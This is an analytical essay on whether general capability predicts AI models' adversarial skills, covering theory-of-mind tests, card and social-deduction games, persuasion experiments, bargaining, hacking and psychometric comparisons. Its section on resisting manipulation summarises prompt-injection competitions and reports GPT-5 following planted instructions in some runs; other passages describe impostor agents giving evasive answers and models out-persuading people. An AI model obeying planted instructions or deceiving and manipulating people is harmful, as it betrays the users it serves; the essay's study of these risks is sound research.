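On a multiple-choice test, the test taker only has to recognise the good reply among the options. In a conversation, a model must think of the reply itself, decide whether it is appropriate at that point, and deal with whatever the other person says next. Someone who made the best choice 81% of the time would still make about four poor choices in twenty turns. Those wouldn't ruin most conversations, but even one can be enough to make the target of a deception suspicious.

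Models also don't always use what they know. In *SimpleToM*, Gu and colleagues (2024) wrote short stories, including one in which Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket without knowing that the crisps are mouldy. GPT-4o nearly always answered correctly that Mary was unaware of the mould. But when asked what she would do next, it was right only about half the time, no better than guessing between the two options. In *a bad definition of agi*, a programmer describes asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to restructure some code. It followed the instructions exactly, then said the change had not been a good idea when the programmer asked. It would have got full marks on a written test of judgement, even though it hadn't applied that judgement when making the change.

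In the study by Wong and colleagues, people's social perception was only moderately correlated with their success in a real conversation. We don't know the correlation for models. It could be lower, because people usually learn to read others by talking to them, while a model can learn to give the same answers from books. A high score on a social test is better evidence that a model has the knowledge needed to manipulate people than that it can actually do so.

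### A definition of general intelligence based on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides general intelligence into ten components worth 10 points each and measures them with tasks adapted from human tests.

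| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are out of date but still in use. The definition's website lists only these two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) takes its figures from the original table.

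Social ability counts for little in the definition. Theory of mind, which falls under on-the-spot reasoning, is worth 2 of the 100 points, so a system could fail every theory-of-mind task and still score 98. GPT-5 got both points and GPT-4 got neither, although GPT-4 had solved 75% of Kosinski's tasks, which shows how much such a score depends on the tasks and the standard for passing. Hendrycks and colleagues count empathy as part of common sense and recognizing facial expressions as part of vision. No component covers persuading, bargaining or deceiving.

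The definition also uses the categories of the human model without the correlations that support them. Ilić and Gignac had mostly not found the same categories in AI scores. The total is an equally weighted sum, which Hendrycks and colleagues call one of many possible configurations. It therefore isn't a g score, and there is no particular reason to expect it to predict anything outside the list.

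*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a sum lets strengths make up for gaps. It instead proposes raising each component's score to a power p, taking the mean, and undoing the power. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and smaller values of p penalise uneven profiles. GPT-5's score falls from 57% to 49% at p = 0.5, and approaches 0 as p does, because GPT-5 scores zero for storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues had themselves warned that a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile.

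*a bad definition of agi* criticizes the test's rules on outside help. Hendrycks and colleagues regard search tools and very long inputs as workarounds that hide a weak memory, but GPT-5 could reason in writing before it answered, which the post considers just as much of a workaround. The post also objects that the test assumes a single, human-like mind and might fail a system made of several simple parts that are intelligent only together. Barring tools makes sense for finding out whether a model has a memory of its own, but much less sense for predicting contests, because the opponent faces the whole system, including its notes and search engine.

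### Do identical perfect scores discredit the tests?

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, argues that tests based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model are fundamentally unsuitable for language models. Reddy scored eight models' answers in two ways, by exact match with the expected answer and by asking another AI model to judge whether the answer was right. On 50 questions of general knowledge, all eight models scored 100% by exact match. Reddy calculates the probability of this as

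(1/2⁵⁰)⁸ ≈ 10⁻¹²⁰

and concludes that the whole framework is invalid.

The calculation treats every answer as a coin flip, but a model can answer easy questions, such as naming the capital of France, without guessing. If each model had a 99.9% chance of answering each question correctly, the probability of 400 correct answers would be 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 67%. Genuine perfect scores would show that the questions were too easy to separate these models. They wouldn't be evidence that the models lacked knowledge, just as a class of adults all passing a spelling test for seven-year-olds wouldn't be evidence that they can't spell.

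However, the scores are probably wrong. Reddy reports that every model scored 100% for exact match, but the judge accepted only 25% to 62% of the same answers, and a judge should accept any answer that exactly matches the expected one. Reddy's example of a model that gets zero for exact match because it answers "Paris" in a full sentence also contradicts the 100% scores, as does the abstract, which describes exact-match scores on knowledge as close to zero. The conversion to IQ looks wrong too. By the judge's verdicts, GPT-5 beat Gemini 2.5 Flash on all four abilities tested, yet Reddy gives GPT-5 an IQ of 100 and Gemini one of 121.

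A smaller point about scoring is still sound. In mathematics, GPT-5 scored 97% according to the judge and 28% by exact match, presumably because it explained its answers at length. Human tests are designed for short answers, and a scoring rule that penalises long ones will underrate a model that gives them. A better scoring rule would fix this without a new theory of machine intelligence.

### Rating tasks by their demands

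Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to avoid relying on human categories that suit machines badly or on correlations between models. Their method, ADeLe, first rates what each question demands on 18 scales, which run from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, five cover branches of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. The story of Sally and Anne might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

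GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people had agreed on. To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers take the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other, and find the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. The time horizon also uses a 50% success threshold, but on only one scale.

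Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the task requires 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. A general capability score might predict this failure but couldn't explain it.

Zhou and colleagues tested such predictions on 15 AI models by training a simple statistical predictor on the demand ratings. Given one question that a model had answered correctly and one that it had got wrong, the predictor assigned the first a higher chance of success 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 81% for kinds of task left out of the training data and 75% for entire benchmarks left out. A language model trained on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks (84%) but slightly worse on new ones (79%), and its accuracy fell much further on new benchmarks.

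The ADeLe Team, which developed the method, also explains why factor analysis suits AI models poorly. It detects only differences between models, so an ability that every model in a sample has, or that every model lacks, can't appear as a factor. If all leading models were equally good at flattering people, for example, a factor analysis of their scores would not reveal the skill, however dangerous it was. The team adds that it is inconsistent to find only one to three factors in models whose abilities are so uneven. I think their own argument removes the inconsistency, because weaknesses that all models share make them uneven compared with people without producing any differences between models.

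ADeLe measures each model separately, so new models don't change the scores of old ones. But it has the same gaps as the benchmarks it draws on. Only about 300 of its 16,108 questions required substantial modelling of other minds. On these, models that reason step by step, such as OpenAI's o1, did clearly better than others, and some still had a fair chance of success at the highest levels of demand. This hints that training for mathematics and coding also helps with social questions, though Zhou and colleagues advise caution because there were so few questions.

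The questions are also all text and involve very little interaction. A researcher could add scales for contests, such as how suspicious the opponent is or how many moves ahead they plan. But the ratings would have to describe the opponent as well as the task, and they would be out of date as soon as the opponent noticed what the model was doing.

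## How AI systems perform against opponents

Researchers have tested enough AI models against people and each other to check, at least roughly, whether general capability predicts success in contests. For comparison, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between ordinary benchmarks in different categories, and 0.90 between a single benchmark and its overall index, though the second figure is somewhat inflated because the index includes the benchmark. If contest scores correlated about this strongly with general scores, contests would look like another kind of task that more capable models do better. A much weaker correlation would suggest either a separate ability or noisy contest scores.

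### Card games with new rules

In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that invents two-player card games with betting and hidden cards. Because the rules are new, a model can't rely on a memorised strategy. Twelve models played 40,412 matches across 50 of these games, each match a single deal against an unidentified model. A model's strength is the number of chips it gains per game relative to the average model, adjusted for the opponents it faced.

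GPT-6 Astra came first at +0.72 and Llama 3.3 70B last at −2.56. The researchers took their general score from LMArena's text leaderboard, which ranks chatbots by people's votes on pairs of answers. This score's rank correlation with card-game strength was 0.75 across eleven models.

That is about as high as the correlation between two ordinary benchmarks, but it depends on including the weaker models. Among the six strongest players, the published scores give a correlation of about −0.3. Claude Fable 5.1 leads those six on LMArena and shares last place in the games, while GPT-6 Astra comes fifth on LMArena and first in the games. The six are too close in strength for their order to mean much, so the study provides little evidence about differences among leading models.

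Shadarevian and colleagues also built six games of other kinds, which ten of the models played. The table gives the rank correlation of each game with strength in the 50 card games and with LMArena. The last column is calculated from their published scores.

| New game | What it involves | With the 50 card games | With LMArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | Secret goals, stealing cards, accusing the opponent | 0.88 | 0.48 |
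| Market Salad | Choosing cards, some of them harmful | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Declare Race | Timing and bluffing | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Board game | Secret goals and limited vision | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Market | Repeated competition to sell products | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Bargaining | A contract with four issues and private values | 0.82 | 0.49 |

With all six games pooled, the card games predicted strength at 0.95 and LMArena scores predicted it at 0.72. When the researchers held LMArena scores constant, the card games still predicted strength at 0.90. The card games seem to measure a strategic ability that a general score only partly reflects.

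LMArena is a questionable general score, though, because it measures which answers people prefer. If it captures general capability poorly, controlling for it removes only part of the effect of general capability, and the rest will look like strategic skill. GPT-6 Astra scores slightly above Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as it does in the card games, but well below it on LMArena. Repeating the analysis with the Epoch index would be a better test.

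The results show more clearly that models' strategic skill carries over between games. After correction for noise, a model's overall strength accounts for about 75% of the variance in strength across the 50 games, or 61% without Llama 3.3 70B. People in Georganas and colleagues' experiment showed no such consistency between two families of games, but that experiment measured depth of reasoning rather than winnings.

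Most of the leading models' advantage seems to come from planning. The gap between strong and weak models was 1.9 chips wider in games where the best move depended heavily on what happened later in the deal. It was narrower in games where the best move depended on who the opponent was. When models reasoned more about the opponent, they didn't win more, even in those games.

In another experiment with similar results, models played against fixed programs, with or without a description of the program's strategy. On a scale where 0 is the worst possible response to the program and 1 is the best, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored about 1 with the description. Without it, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.71. A single deal gives a player little chance to learn about an opponent, so longer contests might better show how well models do this. For now, the correlation of 0.75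 reflects careful calculation under uncertainty more than skill at outwitting a particular person.

### Werewolf, Among Us, poker and chess

Social deduction games test deception more directly. In Werewolf and Among Us, a few players secretly work against the rest, who discuss their suspicions and vote to remove someone. *Hoodwinked* (2023) tested early language models in a similar game, and the more advanced model was the more effective killer in 18 of 24 comparisons. The researchers thought its advantage might come from deceiving the other players during discussions.

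More recent evidence from Milkowski (2026) complicates this. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* analysed 1,100 games of Among Us between AI agents. The impostors seldom told outright lies and mostly gave vague or evasive answers. They did this more under pressure, but it rarely helped them win. If deception hardly affects the result, win rates are a poor measure of deceptive skill. Neither study reports a correlation with general capability.

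Google's Game Arena ranks models at chess, poker and Werewolf. According to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, every pair of models plays over a hundred matches for the chess ranking, which greatly reduces the noise. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes Werewolf as a test of social deduction and poker as a test of managing risk. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led all the rankings. Their lead in such different games hints at a common strategic ability, but both models come from one developer, and nobody seems to have published a correlation between the rankings and a general capability score.

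In 2022, Meta's Cicero reached human level at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. But like AlphaGo and the programs that beat professional poker players, Cicero was specialized for one game.

*LLM CHESS* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.69 between older general models' chess ratings and their scores on a programming benchmark, but the p-value of 0.089 implies a sample of only seven models. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) ranked older general models by their win rates in eight two-player games and compared the ranking with nine existing benchmarks. The highest rank correlation was 0.66, which is close to Epoch AI's median for ordinary benchmarks in different categories. The researchers concluded that their games measure something distinct. The other eight correlations were lower and support that conclusion better.

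### Persuading people

In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that AI would be superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites this prediction, and its main finding is the one in its title. If AI's persuasiveness can improve faster than its general intelligence, a general capability score will understate how persuasive a model is. None of the main persuasion experiments reports a correlation between persuasiveness and such a score, but one compares persuasiveness with the computation used to train a model, a rough guide to capability.

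In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. The model argued for a set position, and the researchers measured people's agreement with that position on a 100-point scale. Models trained with ten times as much computation shifted people's agreement by 1.59 points more, on average.

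The relationship was clearest among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, where the gain was 1.83 points. Among models that companies had refined by their own methods, the gain was only 0.32 points (95% interval −1.18 to 1.85). Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently of equal size, differed by 3.5 points, a gain that would take about 160 times as much computation on the overall trend. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are thought to be considerably larger.

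Size alone doesn't determine how persuasive a model is. But this is weaker evidence for a separate ability, because the changes that made GPT-4o more persuasive may also have improved it at other things.

Training aimed only at persuasion is a better test. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which replies would change a person's mind. At each turn the first model wrote at least 12 replies, and the second chose one. This added 2.32 points for two open models, as much as a 29-fold increase in computation would on the overall trend, but only 0.63 points for models that companies had already refined. The smaller open model, which can run on a laptop, became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Choosing replies this way should not improve a model's mathematics, so developers can raise persuasiveness without raising general capability.

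The more persuasive systems made more factual claims, and more of those claims were false. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, warns that this doesn't mean false claims are more persuasive than true ones. A model that makes many factual claims may run out of reliable ones.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. On whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, a campaign advertisement raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the models raised it by 20.3 on average. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinion by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Grok 4 had the smallest effect of these four, although its developer had reported a score on Humanity's Last Exam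 about twice that of OpenAI's o3.

The ranking also depended on the instructions, which a single persuasion score for each model would not show. When the researchers simply asked the models to persuade, GPT-5 did best, with 20.4 points against 17.4 for Claude. When they asked for arguments based on information, Claude rose to 20.3 and GPT-5 fell to 11.0, the lowest of the four.

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive, but their data are only weak evidence for this. Grok 4 took part in both experiments, so the other models can be compared with it in each. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok grew from 3.2 points with Sonnet 4 to 6.0 with Sonnet 4.5. Gemini's lead grew from 1.4 points to 2.9, and GPT went from 1.0 point behind Grok to 3.8 ahead. But none of these changes is more than about twice its standard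 error, and participants' starting views differed between the two experiments.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 models. It compared only 12 results, so it could easily have missed a difference.

### Bargaining with other models

In Shadarevian and colleagues' bargaining game, two models negotiated a contract. Each was given only its own values and could make claims that the other could not check. Strength in the card games was more closely linked to a model's own earnings (0.82) than to the total value of the deal for both sides (0.54). Strategic skill therefore mostly helped models take a larger share, a kind of success that the human negotiation studies rarely isolate.

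The correlation between performance in bargaining and on LMArena was only 0.49. DeepSeek V3.1 contributed most to the mismatch, ranking fourth of the ten models in bargaining but ninth on LMArena. However, several other models had nearly the same bargaining score, so its exact bargaining rank depends a lot on chance.

Better models do better partly because they avoid bad mistakes. All but one of the models that accepted a deal worse than no deal were among the five weaker ones. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) similarly found that in simulated supply chains, more capable models captured more of the available value and were less likely to sign contracts that left them worse off. Avoiding bad contracts takes arithmetic and attention, which ordinary benchmarks also test, but getting a reluctant opponent to concede may take other abilities.

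Other studies suggest that bargaining skill is hard to measure with one game. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) found that older models with higher benchmark scores generally got better prices and won more often as buyers and sellers, with exceptions. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) found that models' performance varied inconsistently across negotiation games. In all four studies, the opponents were AI models. A person might be more suspicious, or more willing to walk away from an insulting offer.

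### Resisting manipulation

An AI agent that reads emails, web pages or files may come across text planted there to turn it against its user. Resisting such text is a defensive form of adversarial ability. The opponents are often people who change their approach after each failure.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people tried to make 22 models break their own rules. Over 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded. The researchers reran some of the successful attacks on 19 models and report only a limited correlation between the results and scores on the science benchmark GPQA, without giving a coefficient. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and did better on benchmarks, but it was not correspondingly harder to manipulate.

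*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a second competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models. The share that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models with higher GPQA scores were slightly harder to manipulate, but the correlation (−0.31) was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar GPQA scores, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

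The link between capability and resistance to attack was clearer within one developer's models. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against the more capable Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training matter more than its capability. If so, general capability may help when training methods are similar, while differences between developers obscure its effect. The organisers have held the competition several more times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so larger samples should be possible.

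*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models against fixed attacks rather than human opponents. The attacks were instructions planted in files and other material that the models came across while doing software tasks. Across 16 models, attack success had a correlation of −0.28 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. The plot of these results left out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, two of the most capable models. Both can be included if capability is measured by the share of ordinary tasks each model completed. Across the 18 models with that figure, the correlation with attack success is 0.07.

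A more capable model may be more likely to notice that a planted instruction is out of place, but also better at carrying it out. GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a legitimate part of the job. It followed them in 26% of runs and still finished the user's task in 94%.

Resistance to attacks also depends on things outside the model. On a set of tasks where attacks usually worked, adding an explicit warning to the model's instructions cut their success rate from 58% to 14%. When Nguyen and colleagues moved models to different agent software, only 22% of the previously successful attacks still worked. Safeguards can also improve quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart. Experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the second model's safeguards on certain requests. The institute still found weaknesses in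 every system it tested.

The table shows these correlations alongside those for games and bargaining, with rough 95% intervals. The signs for resistance are reversed so that a positive number always means more capable models did better.

| Score against an opponent | General score | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card games, against other models | LMArena | 11 | 0.75 | 0.27 to 0.93 |
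| Chess rating | Programming benchmark | 7 | 0.69 | −0.14 to 0.95 |
| Bargaining, against other models | LMArena | 10 | 0.49 | −0.20 to 0.86 |
| Resistance to human attackers | GPQA | 13 | 0.31 | −0.29 to 0.74 |
| Resistance to planted instructions | MMLU-Pro | 16 | 0.28 | −0.25 to 0.68 |

Only the first interval excludes zero. The intervals overlap so much that even the difference between the first and last rows could be due to chance. Still, two separate studies found almost the same result for resistance, which makes it more likely that resistance is the ability least tied to general capability.

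### Computer security

The Chinese company Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability to limit misuse, by removing material about cyberattacks when it trained the model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%.

Removing the material therefore reduced the model's improvement over its predecessor from 57.5 points to 48, a loss of 17%. The loss is 27% on the S-shaped curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, which accounts for points near the top of a test being harder to gain. By either measure, roughly three quarters or more of the improvement remained, probably because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming and reasoning. The filter may also have missed some of the relevant material. The case shows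 that a developer can change a model's hacking skill separately, but only by a limited amount if the model is to stay good at everything else.

Even within hacking, one skill can improve faster than another. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, while its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A model that is ahead of trend in hacking may be ahead in everything else too. The difference between its scores on Epoch AI's cybersecurity and general indexes, which use the same scale, is a better sign of specialisation.

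In late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models, which anyone can download, were four to eight months behind the best closed models in general capability. In cybersecurity, the gap was six to ten months for most of that year and has since narrowed to four to seven. This comparison is rough, but the gaps are similar, as one would expect if hacking skill and general capability mostly rise together.

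AI models are already helping defenders find software flaws on a large scale. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. These disclosures are weaker evidence of how a model would fare against a defender who noticed the attack and responded.

### How unusual play beat superhuman Go programs

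By 2022, Go programs had been far stronger than any human for several years. Wang, Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), trained a second program solely to beat one of the best, KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it played poorly enough for amateurs to beat easily. Its main method was to let KataGo surround a group of stones and then slowly surround KataGo's stones in turn, which KataGo did not detect until too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

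KataGo's developers then trained it on positions of this kind. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. The defences helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same idea.

No single scale of strength can fit the Go results, because KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo. Shadarevian and colleagues found no clear case of such a cycle among language models. In their card games, the higher-ranked model did better in 41 of the 47 pairs that met, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant. But none of those models had trained to beat a particular opponent, and they had no memory between deals, so they couldn't exploit a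 weakness found in an earlier one.

A human opponent may be able to play the same model many times. In Epoch AI's tests with the complex board game Earthborne Rangers, models have so far shown little sign of learning from repeated play. If the same holds in contests, a person who finds a trick that works against a model could keep using it until the developer retrains the model. Pelrine needed only one such weakness to beat KataGo, and KataGo's strength in ordinary games had not revealed it.

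## Why correlations between individuals may not predict new systems

A correlation between two skills describes how the members of a group differ from one another. Forecasts about AI usually concern a change, such as what will happen when a developer's next model is more generally capable. The correlation across a group and the effect of a change in one member can have opposite signs. The fastest typists often make the fewest errors, because speed and accuracy both come with experience, but a typist who tries to type faster than usual will make more errors.

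### Differences between people and changes within one person

The psychologist Denny Borsboom and two colleagues argued in 2003 that the standard factor model supports causal claims only about differences between people. On this view, differences in g may cause differences in test scores, but g does nothing inside any one person. Weinberger objected that if g is a cause at all, it must act within individuals. Borsboom replied in *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015) that this objection makes clear how strong the assumptions behind such models are.

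With height, the two kinds of claim agree, since a short person standing on a box can reach the same shelf as a tall person. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020) tested whether mental abilities work like this. In the study, 101 adults in their twenties or just over 30 performed nine tasks of speed, memory and working memory on about 100 days each. This gave one set of correlations across people and another for each person across days.

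The general factor was much weaker within people than between them. The researchers measured how evenly the nine tasks contributed to the first principal component, on a scale with a maximum of 3. The figure was 2.93 between people and averaged 1.06 within them after long-term trends were removed. With the trends left in, the within-person figure was 2.08, probably because practice had improved performance on many of the tasks together. AI progress strengthens the correlations between benchmarks in a similar way.

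Schmiedek and colleagues also tried to predict a person's score on one task from that day's scores on the other eight. For almost every task, equations based on differences between people did no better than guessing the person's own average. This may be partly because a person's scores vary little from day to day, so measurement error makes up a larger share of that variation than of the differences between people. Equations based on the person's own pattern did better with the same noisy scores, but they were fitted to the same days they were predicting.

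Correlations between people still provide some evidence about how minds work. Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011) point out in *General intelligence predicts reasoning ability even for evolutionarily familiar content* that if a mental process contributes to an ability, people who differ in the process should also differ in the ability. They gave 112 students at a selective English college 70 problems about whether someone was breaking a rule. In one, a man tells his friends that anyone who orders beer at dinner must buy him a drink at the bar, and the student has to work out which friends to check for cheating.

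As a group, the students were faster and more accurate on problems about cheating or physical danger than on problems with arbitrary rules. Some evolutionary psychologists attribute this advantage to specialised mental mechanisms. Yet students who did well on one kind of problem tended to do well on the others, and their overall accuracy correlated with g. So a whole population can find a skill unusually easy even when individual differences in that skill correlate with g. Likewise, if skill at detecting cheating correlates with other abilities across AI models, the models could still all be good at it or all be bad at it.

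### A century of rising test scores

Average IQ scores rose by about two standard deviations, or 30 points, between 1909 and 2013, an increase known as the Flynn effect. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) estimated this from 271 samples totaling almost 4 million people in 31 countries.

If only g had risen, each test's gain would have been proportional to its g loading, and gains and loadings would have been perfectly correlated. *Is the Flynn effect on g?* (2013) combined 11 results from five papers, covering 16,663 people, and found a correlation of −0.38, which means that tests more closely related to g tended to gain somewhat less.

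Pietschnig and Voracek also found larger gains on tests less related to g. Fluid reasoning scores rose by 0.41 points a year and crystallised scores, which reflect acquired knowledge, by 0.21. But this result depends on their decision to class knowledge tests as the most related to g and reasoning tests as the least. Individual knowledge tests do tend to have high g loadings, but fluid reasoning as a broad ability is closer to g. By contrast, a 2001 study by Colom and colleagues linked larger gains to higher g loadings.

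A newer meta-analysis, *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, covers more than 3,000 score changes up to 2025. Annual changes ranged from a loss of 0.11 points to a gain of 0.30, depending on the ability. According to the paper, the trends are hard to interpret because many tests did not measure the same thing in the same way throughout. The safest conclusion is that different abilities rose at different rates, and that the correlations between people at the start of the century would not have shown which would rise fastest.

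Average scores can also rise while the general factor stays much the same. *Executive function Flynn effects are independent of psychometric g in aging populations* analysed 128,610 Europeans and Israelis (average age 64) who took up to five short tests between 2005 and 2022. Overall, scores rose on all five tests, by 0.9 to 4.0 IQ points a decade. The general factor became significantly stronger in Hungary and Israel and weaker in Greece and Latvia, with no consistent trend across the 22 countries.

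### Gains from practice

Training raises scores much faster than generational change does, but the gains rarely spread to tasks unlike the ones people practised. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, gives the example of memory athletes, who learn to repeat hundreds of digits, while untrained people manage about seven. Among untrained people, this number is weakly correlated with g, but people who raise it by practice do not become geniuses.

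Practice can also change what a task measures. In Schmiedek and colleagues' study, the correlation between working memory and reasoning, corrected for measurement error, was between 0.82 and 0.96 before the hundred days of practice, depending on how quickly the material appeared on the screen. Afterwards, it was between 0.50 and 0.68. In the condition with the largest drop, the shared variance fell from 92% to 26%. The drop was statistically significant in two of the three conditions.

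The most likely explanation is that people had learned tricks specific to these tasks, some more than others. An AI benchmark could lose its correlation with wider ability in the same way if some developers train for it much harder than others. But practice doesn't always weaken the correlation. The memory tasks in the study correlated with outside tests of memory about as well after the hundred days as before.

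### Children and chimpanzees

Differences between species need not follow a general factor either. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 kinds of task to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. If humans simply had more general intelligence than other apes, the children should have led by a similar margin on physical and social tasks.

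On physical tasks, which involved space, quantities, and cause and effect, the children and the chimpanzees both succeeded about 68% of the time, and the orangutans 59%. The chimpanzees were better than the children at using a stick to reach a reward and at combining quantities, but worse at keeping track of hidden objects. On social tasks, such as learning from a demonstration, understanding pointing and following someone's gaze, the children succeeded 74% of the time and the apes 33 to 36%. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* cites similar results for bonobos.

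The comparison on social tasks probably favoured the children somewhat, because the experimenters were all human. The apes had grown up in close contact with people, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The social tasks also tested communication and learning more than competition, so they provide little evidence about adversarial ability.

These results complicate the species comparison Yudkowsky and Soares use to argue that intelligence includes charm. Adult humans are far ahead of chimpanzees in both engineering and oratory, but two-and-a-half-year-old children are clearly ahead only in social skills. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that these early social skills let children learn the other skills from their culture. If so, adult humans' general superiority developed from a more specific advantage, and correlations among adults would not reveal this.

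### How a population of models differs from a population of people

AI models differ more from a human sample than one generation of people differs from the next. At least four differences affect what a correlation between models can predict.

- **Shared training data.** Models learn from overlapping collections of text, whereas people learn from separate lives. A change in that text, such as many more transcripts of negotiations, could improve every new model's bargaining at once without altering the correlations between models.
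- **Descent from earlier models.** Developers often build a new model from an old one or train it on an old one's answers. Ten descendants of one model therefore provide less evidence than ten unrelated models, and a study that counts them as ten will report too narrow a margin of error.
- **Developers' choices.** Developers decide which skills to improve, and sometimes which to suppress, as Moonshot did with hacking. No one designs people to have a particular pattern of abilities.
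- **Scores beyond the human range.** The human correlations come from people with human levels of ability. They can't show what social skill goes with mathematical ability that no person has ever had.

The tests change along with the models. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark designers choose problems that separate the current leading models. Many new reasoning tests appeared in 2024, when developers had begun training models to reason step by step. The post suggests that this change in the tests may partly explain why progress appeared to accelerate that year in both the Epoch Capabilities Index and time horizons. It says this explanation fits the data but does not claim to have proved it.

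The post also proposes that a single scale works because human brains resemble each other and language models resemble each other. If people took AI benchmarks and models took IQ tests, the general factor would be weaker in both groups. A system built on different principles might therefore fit neither scale well. So far, individual models have changed the AI scale only slightly. In his analysis of 19 models on five benchmarks, Krakauer left out each model in turn and recalculated the first component. Removing the most influential model, DeepSeek V3, rotated the component by 5.6 degrees.

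### Pooling several generations

Suppose that three equally large generations of models have average scores of 0, 2 and 4 on programming and the same averages on bluffing. Within each generation, both skills have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to each other. A researcher who pools all the models would calculate the correlation as follows:

1. The overall average is 2 on both skills, so the generations' averages lie −2, 0 and 2 from it. Their variance is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67.
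2. Both skills rise together from one generation to the next, so their covariance is also 2.67.
3. The total variance of each skill is 2.67 + 1 = 3.67.
4. The pooled correlation is 2.67/3.67 = 0.73.

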